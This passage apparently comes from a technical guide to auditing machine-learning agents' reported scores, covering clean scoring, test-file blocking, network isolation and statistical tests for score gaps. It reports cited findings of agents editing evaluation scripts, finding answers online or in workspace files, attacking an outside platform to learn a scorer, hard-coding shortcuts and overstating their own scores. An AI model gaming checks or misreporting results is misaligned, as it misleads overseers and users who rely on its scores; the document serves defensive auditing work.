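The cause of these mismatches is unclear. Atinafu and Cohen suggest errors in the test labels or small differences between copies of the data. Label errors are a poor explanation if both scorers read the same labels. Chance is also doubtful, because no mismatches occurred in the 240 do-nothing episodes in which the scorer was just as unprotected but the test files were blocked. If each of the 11 mismatches had been equally likely to occur in either regime, the probability of all 11 occurring in the regime with unblocked test files would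 be about 1 in 2,000. Something about that regime probably caused them.

Clean scoring raised the natural agents' median running time by about 25 to 31%, while blocking the test files added only a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the increase from clean scoring to extra trusted checks and to how often these agents evaluate their work. With the do-nothing agent, both protections together added about 2%. An auditor who scores only the final submission runs one evaluation, so the 25 to 31% increase applies mainly when trusted scoring runs throughout the agent's work.

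### How often the agents tampered unprompted

In the natural episodes, agents using either language model tried to change the evaluation code 50% of the time. The logs contained no attempts to read test data during training. Half of all episodes ended with a compromised result when the scorer was unprotected, but none did when the scoring code was clean. Without protection, reported scores were often well above the reference scores.

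The 50% figure is a poor guide to what other agents would do. The two models differ greatly in size, so their identical rates are suspicious. Each model's natural episodes were split evenly between the two agents. If one agent edited the scorer every time and the other never did, the combined rate would be 50% with either model.

Atinafu and Cohen report only the combined rate, so this explanation remains a guess. They say that both agents worked under the same default instruction to improve the score. If one agent did all the tampering, the cause might be some other difference between them, such as additional text in the prompt or the way each agent turns the model's output into edits. Separate rates would show whether only one agent tampered.

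The counting rule also applies regardless of the agent's purpose. An episode counts as an attempt if the agent proposes any edit to the evaluation script or otherwise changes how the score is computed or reported. TinyLlama and Qwen1.5 were small models from 2024, and a weak model might rewrite an evaluation script simply because it has mistaken that script for the training script.

Cole and colleagues tested much stronger models and used a narrower rule, counting an attempt only when the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the work. They found attempts in 1.3% of trials. That figure is not directly comparable with the 50%, because the rules, tasks and models all differ. The defence works whatever the true rate is, because a clean scorer makes an edit harmless whether the agent made it by mistake or on purpose.

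Another weakness of the natural episodes is that, in the regimes without a clean scorer, the reference script also sits in the workspace, where the agent may edit it. An agent that changed both scripts in the same way could inflate both scores and leave no gap between them. The reference score is fully protected only in the regimes where it equals the reported score by construction.

### What logs and blocked connections miss

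Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that the access log records files opened within the process that runs the episode but can miss files opened by other programs that this process starts. For example, a training script could use the operating system's copy command to duplicate the test file under a new name and then open the duplicate. The log would show only the duplicate's harmless-looking name. Logging at the level of the operating system would catch the copying, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file.

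Keeping the test file off the agent's machine is safer still, as Cole and colleagues do with their hidden cases. But an auditor can leave a copy there by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a configuration file they could open. Before a run, an auditor can search the whole workspace for the reference labels and distinctive rows of the reference inputs.

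The hash of an evaluation script likewise covers only that file, while the score can also depend on settings, stored models and installed packages. Atinafu and Cohen list checks on these as future work. An auditor could hash every file that affects the score, but it is simpler to score on a clean machine that has none of the agent's versions of those files.

The internet is harder to control because it may hold answers that the auditor has never seen. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three Cybench challenges and o3 solved one by finding published solutions online. According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, the company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

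Cutting off the agent's internet access would prevent this, but machine learning engineers often need to download packages and pretrained models. Blocking Hugging Face removes useful material along with the answers, because the site hosts many of those models. Many agents also need a connection to reach the language model that runs them. The *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* sends that traffic through a proxy, a program that relays only permitted requests. Its agents can call their language model but can't download anything, so all the software they need must already be on the machine.

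FDE-Bench's proxy also lets agents reach sites that distribute software packages, and it logs the requests. Allowing access to those sites would have been too permissive for CAISI's software repair tasks. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages a task required, but o3 used it to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix, sometimes by installing the latest version as an ordinary package. Package access could also expose labels in machine learning tasks, because some packages include well-known datasets with their labels.

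Cole and colleagues let agents search a stored copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, which was before the tasks were released. The search tools run outside the agent's machine, which has no other network access. The team searched the copy for 1,100 items created after a chosen cutoff date and found none. In a separate check, 4 of 600 search sessions returned material that was too recent or had no clear date. A dated copy keeps out solutions that people post after the tasks become public, but it doesn't remove older pages that already contain the answers.

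Blocking an agent's network access is a much stronger safeguard than asking the agent to stay off the network. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked an outside platform, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests how software agents manage their memory over several sessions, relies on a prompt telling the agent not to make network calls, since its containers need a network connection to reach the language model. The containers' file isolation is stronger. To test it, the experimenters placed a marker, called a canary, where the agent should have no access. They confirmed that the agent's container couldn't reach the canary or see the folders with the reference solutions. *DreamBench-SWE* claims only that its benchmark files are isolated from the agent, not that the network is.

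## Comparing the reported score with the reference score

Even an honest agent's reported score rarely equals its reference score. Before looking for the cause of a gap, the auditor needs to know whether it is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter.

### The gap and its sign

For a metric where a higher score is better, such as accuracy, the gap is the reported score minus the reference score. For a metric where a lower score is better, such as an average error, the subtraction runs the other way:

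$$\text{gap} = \text{reference score} - \text{reported score}.$$

A positive gap then means inflation for either kind of metric. In Jin and colleagues' electricity task, the agent measured an error of 29.24, but its error when graded was 234.15, so the gap is 204.91. An auditor who subtracted in the usual order would get −204.91 and might conclude that the agent had understated its performance. This mistake is easy to make when a set of tasks mixes both kinds of metric, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where a higher score is better in 18 of the 34 tasks and a lower score is better in the other 16.

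### Putting different metrics on one scale

An auditor who wants the average gap over many tasks can't add 204.91 units of electricity error to 0.04 of accuracy. One option is to measure each score from a baseline, such as the score of the unmodified starting program. The baseline needs its own score on each set, because subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the gap unchanged. If $A$ is the agent's model and $B$ the baseline, the adjusted gap for a higher-is-better metric is

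$$(A_{\text{visible}} - B_{\text{visible}}) - (A_{\text{reference}} - B_{\text{reference}}).$$

This adjustment helps when one set happens to be harder. *The Ladder* analyses a Kaggle contest on photo quality in which the top 50 submissions tended to have slightly higher losses on the public set than on the private one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The public set probably happened to contain more hard examples. A baseline would face the same examples, so subtracting its scores would remove some of the difference, but might not remove all of it, because examples that are hard for a good model may not be hard for a crude one. The adjusted gap is also still in the task's own units, so it can only be averaged over tasks that share a metric.

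Cole and colleagues remove the units by expressing each score as a share of the distance from a baseline $b$ to a ceiling $c$, their estimate of what is attainable:

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right),$$

where $r$ is the score. The fraction also works for errors, because its top and bottom both change sign.

The choice of baseline and ceiling affects the size of the gap. Suppose an agent reports 0.90 and the reference score is 0.86. With a baseline of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1.00, the two scores cover 80% and 72% of the range, a gap of 8 percentage points. With a baseline of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.92, they cover 83% and 50%, a gap of 33 points. Many ceilings are uncertain. Of the 26 that Cole and colleagues use, only six are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle. Most of the others are estimates, and two are targets that the task authors set.

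Limiting the result to between 0 and 1 can hide part of a large gap. If the electricity task had a baseline error of 100 and a ceiling of 20 (invented numbers), the reported error would convert to a score of 88%. The error measured in grading would convert to −168%, which the formula raises to 0, so the gap would shrink from 256 percentage points to 88. A cap at the top can also make different models look equal. In Cole and colleagues' task on detecting faults in machine bearings, the score stops rising at a fixed target. Every submission reached that target on the data the agents could see, so those scores couldn't be used to rank them.

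Ranks avoid the need for a baseline or a ceiling. Chen and colleagues rank the agents on each task and convert the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$z = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}-1}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of agents. The best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. However, ranks discard the size of a gap. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent that copied the visible labels scored 1.00 on the visible set and 0.00 on the hidden set. In another, an agent that did the same scored 1.00 and 0.97. Both had the top visible rank, and how far each fell on the hidden set depended on how the other agents did.

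Ranks can also change a lot when scores barely do, because many contestants may have almost the same score. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes for this reason. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search benchmark, resampled the test queries 1,000 times to see how stable the ranks were. The top public entry's rank was much less certain on the private set, which had 45 queries, than on the public set, which had 5,793.

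Normalised gaps are therefore most useful for averaging over tasks. For a single run, the auditor should test the raw scores, whose chance error is easier to calculate.

### Rescoring the same predictions

When the auditor runs clean scoring code on the predictions that the agent saved for the visible set, the result should match the reported score up to rounding. If the agent reports an accuracy of 0.90, rounded to two decimal places, the exact value should be between 0.895 and 0.905, so rounding can't explain a result of 0.88 from the clean code.

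A mismatch may still have an innocent explanation, such as the agent using a different version of the metric. Micro-F1, which pools all the labels before calculating one score, usually differs from the average of the separate F1 scores for each label. Atinafu and Cohen label a mismatch inconclusive unless there is other evidence of tampering or leakage.

If the auditor has to run the model again instead of scoring saved predictions, the model's own randomness can change the result. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance that comes from answering each question only once then averages 1/6. Two runs on the same 500 questions would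 differ with a standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1/6}{500}} \approx 0.026.$$

A difference of 0.02 between the runs would be unremarkable. Averaging ten answers to each question would cut the standard error to about 0.008. Miller advises against reducing the randomness by changing the temperature, the setting that controls it, because this also changes the model's behaviour.

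### Scoring on different examples

A fresh reference set adds sampling error, the luck of which examples are drawn. For accuracy, each example scores 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, the variance of one such score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent examples divides the variance by $n$. When the visible and reference sets are independent, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on sets of $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, the standard error of the gap is therefore

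$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

The true accuracies are unknown, so the auditor uses the measured ones. The table applies the formula to a reported accuracy of 0.90 and a reference accuracy of 0.86:

| Visible examples | Reference examples | Standard error | Gap of 0.04 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0065 | 6.2 |
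| 5,000 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.8 |

If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of data, chance alone produces a positive gap of at least 1.2 standard errors about one time in nine. It almost never produces a gap of 6.2 standard errors. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and chance produces a positive gap larger than that about 2.5% of the time.

With only 50 reference examples, an audit misses most gaps of ordinary size. If an agent reports an accuracy of 0.90 on 5,000 visible examples, the gap between the two scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors only when the model gets 39 or fewer of the 50 reference examples right. The audit would therefore miss the inflation about 92% of the time if the model's true accuracy were 0.86, and still about one time in five if it were 0.74.

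Small sets are common. Eight of Chen and colleagues' 34 tasks have fewer than 100 hidden examples, and one has 14. Reporting a score to more decimal places doesn't make it more precise. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a contest entry whose public score was measured on 103 images. The score showed effects to five decimal places, but its noise was about 0.005 to 0.008. A public improvement of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of being in the right direction, and improvements below about 0.01 tended not to hold on the private set.

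### When the formula fails

The standard error formula assumes that the examples are independent. If a test set has five images of each of 200 patients, and a model tends to classify all five correctly or all five incorrectly, the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 200 independent images. At an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is then 0.021 instead of 0.009.

Miller's clustered standard error handles cases between these extremes. The auditor subtracts the average score $\bar{s}$ from each example's score $s_i$, adds up the results within each group $c$, squares each group's total and combines them:

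$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

If errors within a group tend to occur together, the group totals are large and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. Roelofs and colleagues' data include an extreme case, a contest with about 4,000 test examples that were brain recordings from seven people. It was one of the few contests with a large difference between public and private scores.

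The formula is also unreliable for small sets with scores near 0 or 1. If a model gets all 45 examples right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 0.94 would get all 45 right about 6% of the time. For accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which avoid this problem by using exact binomial probabilities.

Other metrics need different methods. AUC depends on pairs of examples, and a few large errors can dominate a root mean squared error. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On a set of 49 examples, a single prediction that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 adds 0.14 to the average loss.

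For these metrics, the auditor can use the bootstrap. A computer draws examples at random from each set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has two new sets of the original sizes. It calculates the gap between their scores and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of these gaps estimates the standard error. With grouped data, the computer should draw whole groups. The bootstrap requires predictions or scores for individual examples, so Roelofs and colleagues couldn't use it for AUC or log loss because Kaggle had released only overall scores. It also can't make up for a tiny sample, since it only reuses the examples already there.

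Roelofs and colleagues tested accuracy differently. Given a submission's total mistakes on both sets, they calculated how often randomly dividing the examples between the sets would produce a difference in accuracy at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With 20 mistakes in 200 visible examples and 28 in 200 reference examples, about 28% of random divisions would do so.

An auditor can also check the whole method on a case with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. If such a test finds differences too often, the standard errors are probably too small. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors for language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A gap that appears to be 2 standard errors would then be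 0.8 to 1.2.

### Retrained models and paired comparisons

Some auditors rerun the agent's training program instead of scoring its saved model, as Jin and colleagues do. Training usually starts from random values and uses the examples in a random order, so the new model will differ from the old one. Suppose this makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reported and reference scores now come from two separately trained models, which adds $2 \times 0.01^2$ to the squared standard error. With 5,000 examples in each set, the standard error rises from 0.0065 to 0.016, and the gap of 0.04 falls from 6.2 standard errors to 2.6. The auditor can estimate this variation by training the model several times with different random seeds, or avoid it by scoring the saved model.

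An agent may claim an improvement, for instance that its final model is 0.05 more accurate than the starting one. The auditor can check this by scoring both models on the reference set and comparing their results example by example, which removes some of the chance error. This doesn't work for the gap between the reported and reference scores, because the visible and reference sets contain different examples.

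Suppose the final model gets 900 of 1,000 reference examples right and the starting model gets 880. Treating these as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.014, so the improvement of 0.02 is only 1.4 standard errors. If the final model alone is right on 40 examples and the starting model alone on 20, the paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0077,$$

where 0.06 is the share of examples on which only one model is right. The improvement is now 2.6 standard errors. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise to the comparison. The auditor can then check whether 0.05 is a plausible value for the true improvement.

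### Setting a tolerance in advance

With a large enough set, even a trivial gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In one contest that Roelofs and colleagues examined, with 198,856 test examples and top accuracies of around 55%, a difference of half a percentage point between the public and private sets would be about 2 standard errors. An auditor therefore needs a tolerance, the largest gap that wouldn't matter for the purpose of the audit. The auditor should set it before seeing the scores, because a tolerance chosen afterwards could be adjusted to pass or fail a particular agent.

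The auditor then compares the tolerance with a 95% interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the measured gap is 0.04. With 200 examples in each set, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the reported score could be inflated by as much as 0.10 or not at all. With 5,000 examples in each set, the interval runs from 0.027 to 0.053. The whole interval is above the tolerance, so the gap is too large.

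A small reference set makes almost any gap look like chance, so a gap below 1.96 standard errors doesn't show that a reported score is accurate. The auditor can conclude that the score is consistent with the reference only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies below the tolerance. At an accuracy of 0.90 and a tolerance of 0.02, each set needs about 3,500 examples for an honestly reported score to pass this test four times out of five.

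### Checking many runs

Rare false alarms add up when an auditor checks many runs. In an audit of 400 runs, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors would flag about ten honest runs by chance. If 1.3% of the runs contained cheating, the rate of attempts that Cole and colleagues found, the audit would catch at most about five real cases.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, offers two standard corrections for testing many runs. Both use p-values, the probability for each run that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of runs, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm below 5%. With 400 runs, the largest gap has to exceed about 3.7 standard errors to be flagged.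 The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged runs. It suits an auditor choosing which logs to read, while Holm's method is better when a flag will lead directly to an accusation. With either method, the auditor must count every run tested, including those that looked unremarkable.

Averaging the gap over many runs can reveal inflation too small to detect in any one run. If 100 runs each have a gap of about 0.02 with a standard error of 0.032, no single gap can be distinguished from noise. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.0032, so it is more than 6 standard errors above zero. The average shows that the reported scores are inflated as a group, but not which runs are responsible.

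The errors aren't independent if all 100 runs use the same two sets of examples. A visible set that happens to be easy raises every reported score, and averaging doesn't remove that effect, so runs on different tasks give better evidence. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that something similar distorted their p-values, because many contestants used similar models and Kaggle scored them all on the same split of the data.

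The gap can also vary widely between tasks. Cole and colleagues report an average gap of 17.6 points over 21 tasks, with a 95% interval from 16.0 to 19.3, but the gaps on individual tasks range from −2.6 to 69.9 points. If we treat these tasks as a sample of possible engineering tasks, the standard error is about 4.8 points and the interval is roughly 8 to 27. The published interval is therefore too narrow to describe engineering tasks in general, although the average is clearly above zero with either interval. Without the two tasks that have gaps of nearly 70 points, the average falls to 12.

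### A decision procedure

The following procedure returns one of three verdicts on a reported score:

1. Before seeing either score, fix the metric, its direction, the tolerance, the size of the reference set and the correction for the number of runs.
2. Rescore the agent's saved predictions on the visible set with clean code. If the reported score is better by more than rounding and measured randomness allow, return "inflated".
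3. Otherwise, score the model on the reference set. Calculate the gap and its standard error, allowing for groups and for any retraining.
4. Calculate the 95% interval, or a wider one when checking many runs. Return "inflated" if the whole interval is above the tolerance, "consistent" if the whole interval is below it, and "cannot tell" otherwise.

After a "cannot tell" verdict, the auditor can repeat the test with a larger reference set. But adding a few examples at a time until the verdict changes would raise the number of false alarms, because each repeated test can produce one by chance. Choosing the best of many candidates can inflate a score without any cheating, so an "inflated" verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the agent cheated.

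The table shows the procedure applied, with a tolerance of 0.02, to the four invented agents that each reported a score of 0.90 on 500 visible examples. The reference set has 5,000 fresh examples.

| What the agent did | Gap after rescoring old data | Gap on fresh data (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked honestly | 0 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | Cannot tell |
| Edited the scorer | 0.12 | Not needed | Inflated |
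| Trained on the test labels | 0 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | Inflated |
| Kept the best of many attempts | 0 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | Cannot tell |

The two verdicts are uncertain because the visible set is small. It alone contributes a standard error of 0.013, so even unlimited reference examples wouldn't resolve them. However, an auditor who only wants to know whether 0.90 describes the model fairly, regardless of why it is high, can treat it as a fixed claim and count only the reference set's sampling error. The honest agent's interval then shrinks to between 0.001 and 0.019, which makes its score consistent. The interval for the agent that kept its best attempt becomes 0.03 to 0.05, which makes its score inflated, even though luck in the visible examples may be the whole reason.

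## Score gaps that arise without cheating

An agent can follow every rule and still report a score that its model won't reach on new data. It may have picked the candidate that scored highest out of many, partly by luck, or it may have tested them only on cases that resemble one another. An auditor needs to know how large such gaps usually are, because a gap points to tampering or leakage only when it is larger than honest work would produce.

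### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose an agent trains 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, and scores them all on 500 visible examples. The standard error of each score is about 0.018, so about 95 of the 100 scores fall between 0.765 and 0.835. The agent submits the model with the highest score. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value:

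$$0.80 + 2.51 \times 0.018 \approx 0.845.$$

The agent reports a score of about 0.845, and the reference score is about 0.80. The gap is about 0.045 even though the agent calculated every number correctly.

This selection effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ten candidates produce an average bias of 0.028, and 1,000 produce 0.058. Enlarging the visible set reduces the bias more than testing fewer candidates does. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the bias for 100 candidates falls to 0.014.

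Real candidates usually share code and training data, so they tend to fail on the same examples. Part of each model's luck is then common to all of them, and it raises or lowers every score together without helping any one model to win. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected bias for 100 candidates is

$$2.51 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

An auditor can estimate $\rho$ from saved predictions. If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on 32% of the examples. If this happens on only 8% of the examples, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the bias halves to 0.022. If it happens on 2%, the bias falls to 0.011.

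So far all the candidates have been equally good. Suppose instead that their true accuracies vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.018, the same as the chance error. The winner then scores 0.863 on average and has a true accuracy of 0.832. Its score is 0.032 too high, but it is also 0.032 more accurate than a typical candidate. Scores can therefore help an agent choose which model to submit even when they estimate accuracy poorly.

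### Lucky scores in long searches

In a long search, a misleading score can also affect what the agent builds next. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on MLE-bench by Toledo and colleagues (2025). When Toledo and colleagues chose final submissions by test score instead of validation score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Their agents' results also got worse when searches ran longer, which they attributed to the search overfitting to the validation data.

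The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what better selection could achieve. Choosing by test score also favors attempts that were lucky on the test set, so some of the improvement would disappear on a fresh one. Cole and colleagues found signs of this in an OWE-Bench task on designing concrete buildings. They picked one attempt out of eight, either by its score on the provided buildings or by its score on the hidden ones. On 16 new buildings, the attempts picked by hidden score did slightly worse than those picked by provided score, by 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1.

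Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that noisy scores, rather than overfitting, caused most of the problems in earlier searches. Agents in those searches often made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. A candidate could score highest because its split was easy or because a bug inflated its score, and the search would then build on it.

To remove this noise, they divide the labelled training data once, before the search begins. The agents train on 80% of it. Another 10% is used to score candidates during the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The agents never see the labels in these two smaller sets. When an agent finishes a candidate, a program outside its workspace scores it and returns only the score. The reference score comes from the MLE-bench test set, which is not used in the search or the final choice.

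They ran their agent with and without this arrangement on 30 MLE-bench competitions, usually three times each. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission would beat:

| Search time | Fixed hidden sets | Self-reported scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
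| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the last two differences as 13.0 and 18.4 points in their text, which doesn't match the averages in their results table. By either set of figures, the benefit is large compared with the standard errors of about 4 points. The agent stopped improving after 24 hours with self-reported scores but continued to improve with fixed hidden sets.

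Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested directly whether the search had overfitted to the set that scored its candidates. Overfitting should have made submissions chosen on that set do worse on the test set as the search went on, but they kept improving. Choosing with the untouched 10% was only marginally better. The researchers conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused most of the decline in earlier work, though they expect that true overfitting could appear once agents have more computing time.

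The calculation for 100 candidates suggests why separate validation splits do so much harm. If each candidate has its own split, the chance errors in their scores are closer to independent than on a common set, where similar models share most of their error. The timing also fits this explanation, because most of the difference was already there after three hours, before overfitting had much time to build up. However, outside scoring also removes bugs and dishonest self-reports, so the whole difference of 15 to 20 points can't be attributed to lucky splits.

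The experiment is also limited for an auditor because percentile rank on the test set shows whether the search picked good models, but not whether their scores were accurate. In the example with 100 equally good models, picking the luckiest doesn't lower true accuracy, but its score is still 0.045 too high.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) also tests a hidden validation set, but in a simpler kind of search. The paper studies harnesses, the programs that run a language model's code and organise its search. It measures a "selection gap", the difference in percentile between the submission with the best test score and the one with the best validation score. An audit instead compares two scores for the same submission.

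Their agents made independent attempts at 29 MLE-bench tasks, with up to six hours for each attempt and 12 hours in total. The experimenters compared ordinary attempts with three possible remedies:

| Remedy | Chosen submission | Best in hindsight | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
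| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Shared starting program | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

The hidden validation set narrowed the selection gap by about one point, but the intervals overlap widely, and Brilliantov and colleagues say they had too little statistical power for strong conclusions. Their result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the much larger benefit in the Meta team's experiment. The two searches also differed. In the Meta team's search, a misleading score could send later work in the wrong direction. The attempts in Brilliantov and colleagues' search were independent, so a misleading score could affect only the final choice.

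The shared starting program gave the smallest selection gap, mainly because the best submission got worse. The submission selected using the agents' scores was no better than the one selected without any remedy. A small selection gap is not in itself a sign of success, since an agent that submitted the same poor model every time would have no gap.

In a comparison of 24-hour searches, one long session by a single agent had a selection gap of 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 for independent attempts. The best submissions in hindsight scored almost the same, 71.2 and 71.0, but the chosen ones scored 69.3 and 64.2, so the long session did better mostly because it chose its submission better. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent in one session tends to reuse the same validation split, which makes its scores comparable, while independent attempts each design their own. They haven't tested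 this explanation, but it agrees with what Hambardzumyan and colleagues found.

### Cases the agents did not test

Fixed validation data can't help with a weakness that those data never expose. In OWE-Bench, where agents scored 18 points higher on provided cases than on hidden ones, the gap depended heavily on how the two kinds of case were related. Cole and colleagues sorted 21 tasks into three groups:

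| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 |

The average for similar cases comes mostly from two software tasks. The gap was 54 points for writing a shorter script that reproduces a series of database changes, and 25 points for writing a faster version of a small Python interpreter. The remaining seven tasks averaged 2.2 points, and the gap in the chess task was 0.1.

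For each of the tasks where the provided scores were least reliable, Cole and colleagues examined one model's failed attempts. In the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 stress-tested only patterns that its compression rules already handled. In the interpreter task, GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of speeding up the interpreter. A hidden set drawn from the same source exposed both weaknesses because a program can fit particular examples without handling the general case.

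Such shortcuts are close to cheating. When Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast paths for the public functions in the interpreter task, the reviewers did count it as an exploit. But exploits were too rare to explain the average gap.

The scoring rules also widen gaps in software tasks. The verifier checks that a program is correct before it scores speed or size, so failing a hidden case can reduce the whole score to zero. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

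The agents underestimated these gaps. After each run, the same model read the instructions and the log, then estimated its scores on both kinds of case. These were the forecasts that overshot the hidden scores by 21 points. The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points, even though the prompt mentioned that the hidden cases might differ. They also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but the score fell within the range in only 55% of runs.

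On 14 tasks, the models closely forecast their scores on the provided cases but expected a gap of 7 points when it was actually 20, so misjudging the provided cases wasn't the main cause. The models made these forecasts after the runs, so the forecasts aren't the same as scores that agents report when they submit. But Cole and colleagues also searched the logs for estimates that agents had made while working. They found such estimates in 89% of runs, and the estimates were 25 points too high on average.

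Asking agents to check their work more carefully made little difference. In two tasks, Cole and colleagues had agents spend another hour on finished submissions. They told some agents only to improve the submission, and told others to compare every change with the existing version on the provided cases and resubmit the original if nothing did better. Agents given the second instruction resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better (a difference of −0.1 points, 95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that ended with a worse submission, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or risen, so the agents' own tests did not reveal the decline.

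Provided scores were still useful for choosing between attempts, as in the earlier example with candidates of unequal quality. Picking one of eight attempts by its provided score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what picking by the hidden score would have gained. But provided scores tended to capture a smaller share of the possible gain on tasks with larger gaps. Cole and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the two measures.

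### How large is an honest gap?

An auditor can't judge an agent's conduct from the score gap alone. As an invented example, suppose an audit finds a gap of 0.08. If honest agents' gaps on the same two sets average 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then 0.08 is unremarkable. If honest gaps average 0.01 with the same standard deviation, then 0.08 is 3.5 standard deviations above the average and needs another explanation.

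Subtracting a baseline's gap helps correct for harder hidden cases. Cole and colleagues did this for the concrete building task, using the best-known designs as a fixed baseline. The gap for six models exceeded the gap for these designs by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was linked to building size, because size carries more weight in the hidden set. Roughly 0.05 remains unexplained, and given the wide interval, the true remainder could be much smaller.

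The raw gap on this task, averaged over all 14 models, was only 0.031. That average covers more models than the control does, so an auditor can't subtract one figure from the other to find the gap of the best-known designs. But a fixed design can raise the estimate of inflation as well as lower it. If the hidden buildings were easier, an honest score would be higher on them, and the raw gap could be zero even if the reported scores were inflated.

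A fixed design corrects for differences between the sets but not for the selection effect, because nobody chose it from 100 candidates by its visible score. To estimate a normal gap for a long search, the auditor needs runs of similar length with a similar number of candidates and no cheating. The auditor could run the same agent without access to the scoring code or labels, and check the logs for leakage. If a run with access to the labels has a much larger gap, that access is a likely cause.

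An agent's gap can also be compared with those of other agents on the same tasks. Thirteen of Cole and colleagues' 14 models had average gaps between 10 and 22 points, while Gemini 4 Argon's was 35. Since all the models worked on the same tasks, harder hidden cases alone don't explain the difference. Cheating doesn't explain much of it either. The reviewers found exploit attempts in 5.3% of Argon's trials, and even if each of those had a gap of 100 points, they would add only about 5 points to its average. Cole and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned in training to fit the tests they can see, but they haven't tested this.

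A published method can be a misleading baseline if it was tuned on the visible set. Its visible score is already inflated, so subtracting its score gap from the agent's would hide some of the agent's inflation. The auditor should know how the baseline was made, and preferably use several baselines.

The baseline matters only for judging whether the agent did something unusual. A user whose data resemble the reference set should still expect the reference score, even if every honest agent reports a higher one.

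### How a reference set wears out

An agent that can submit repeatedly and see its exact reference score each time can work out the labels one by one. It can also inflate its score without being certain of any label.

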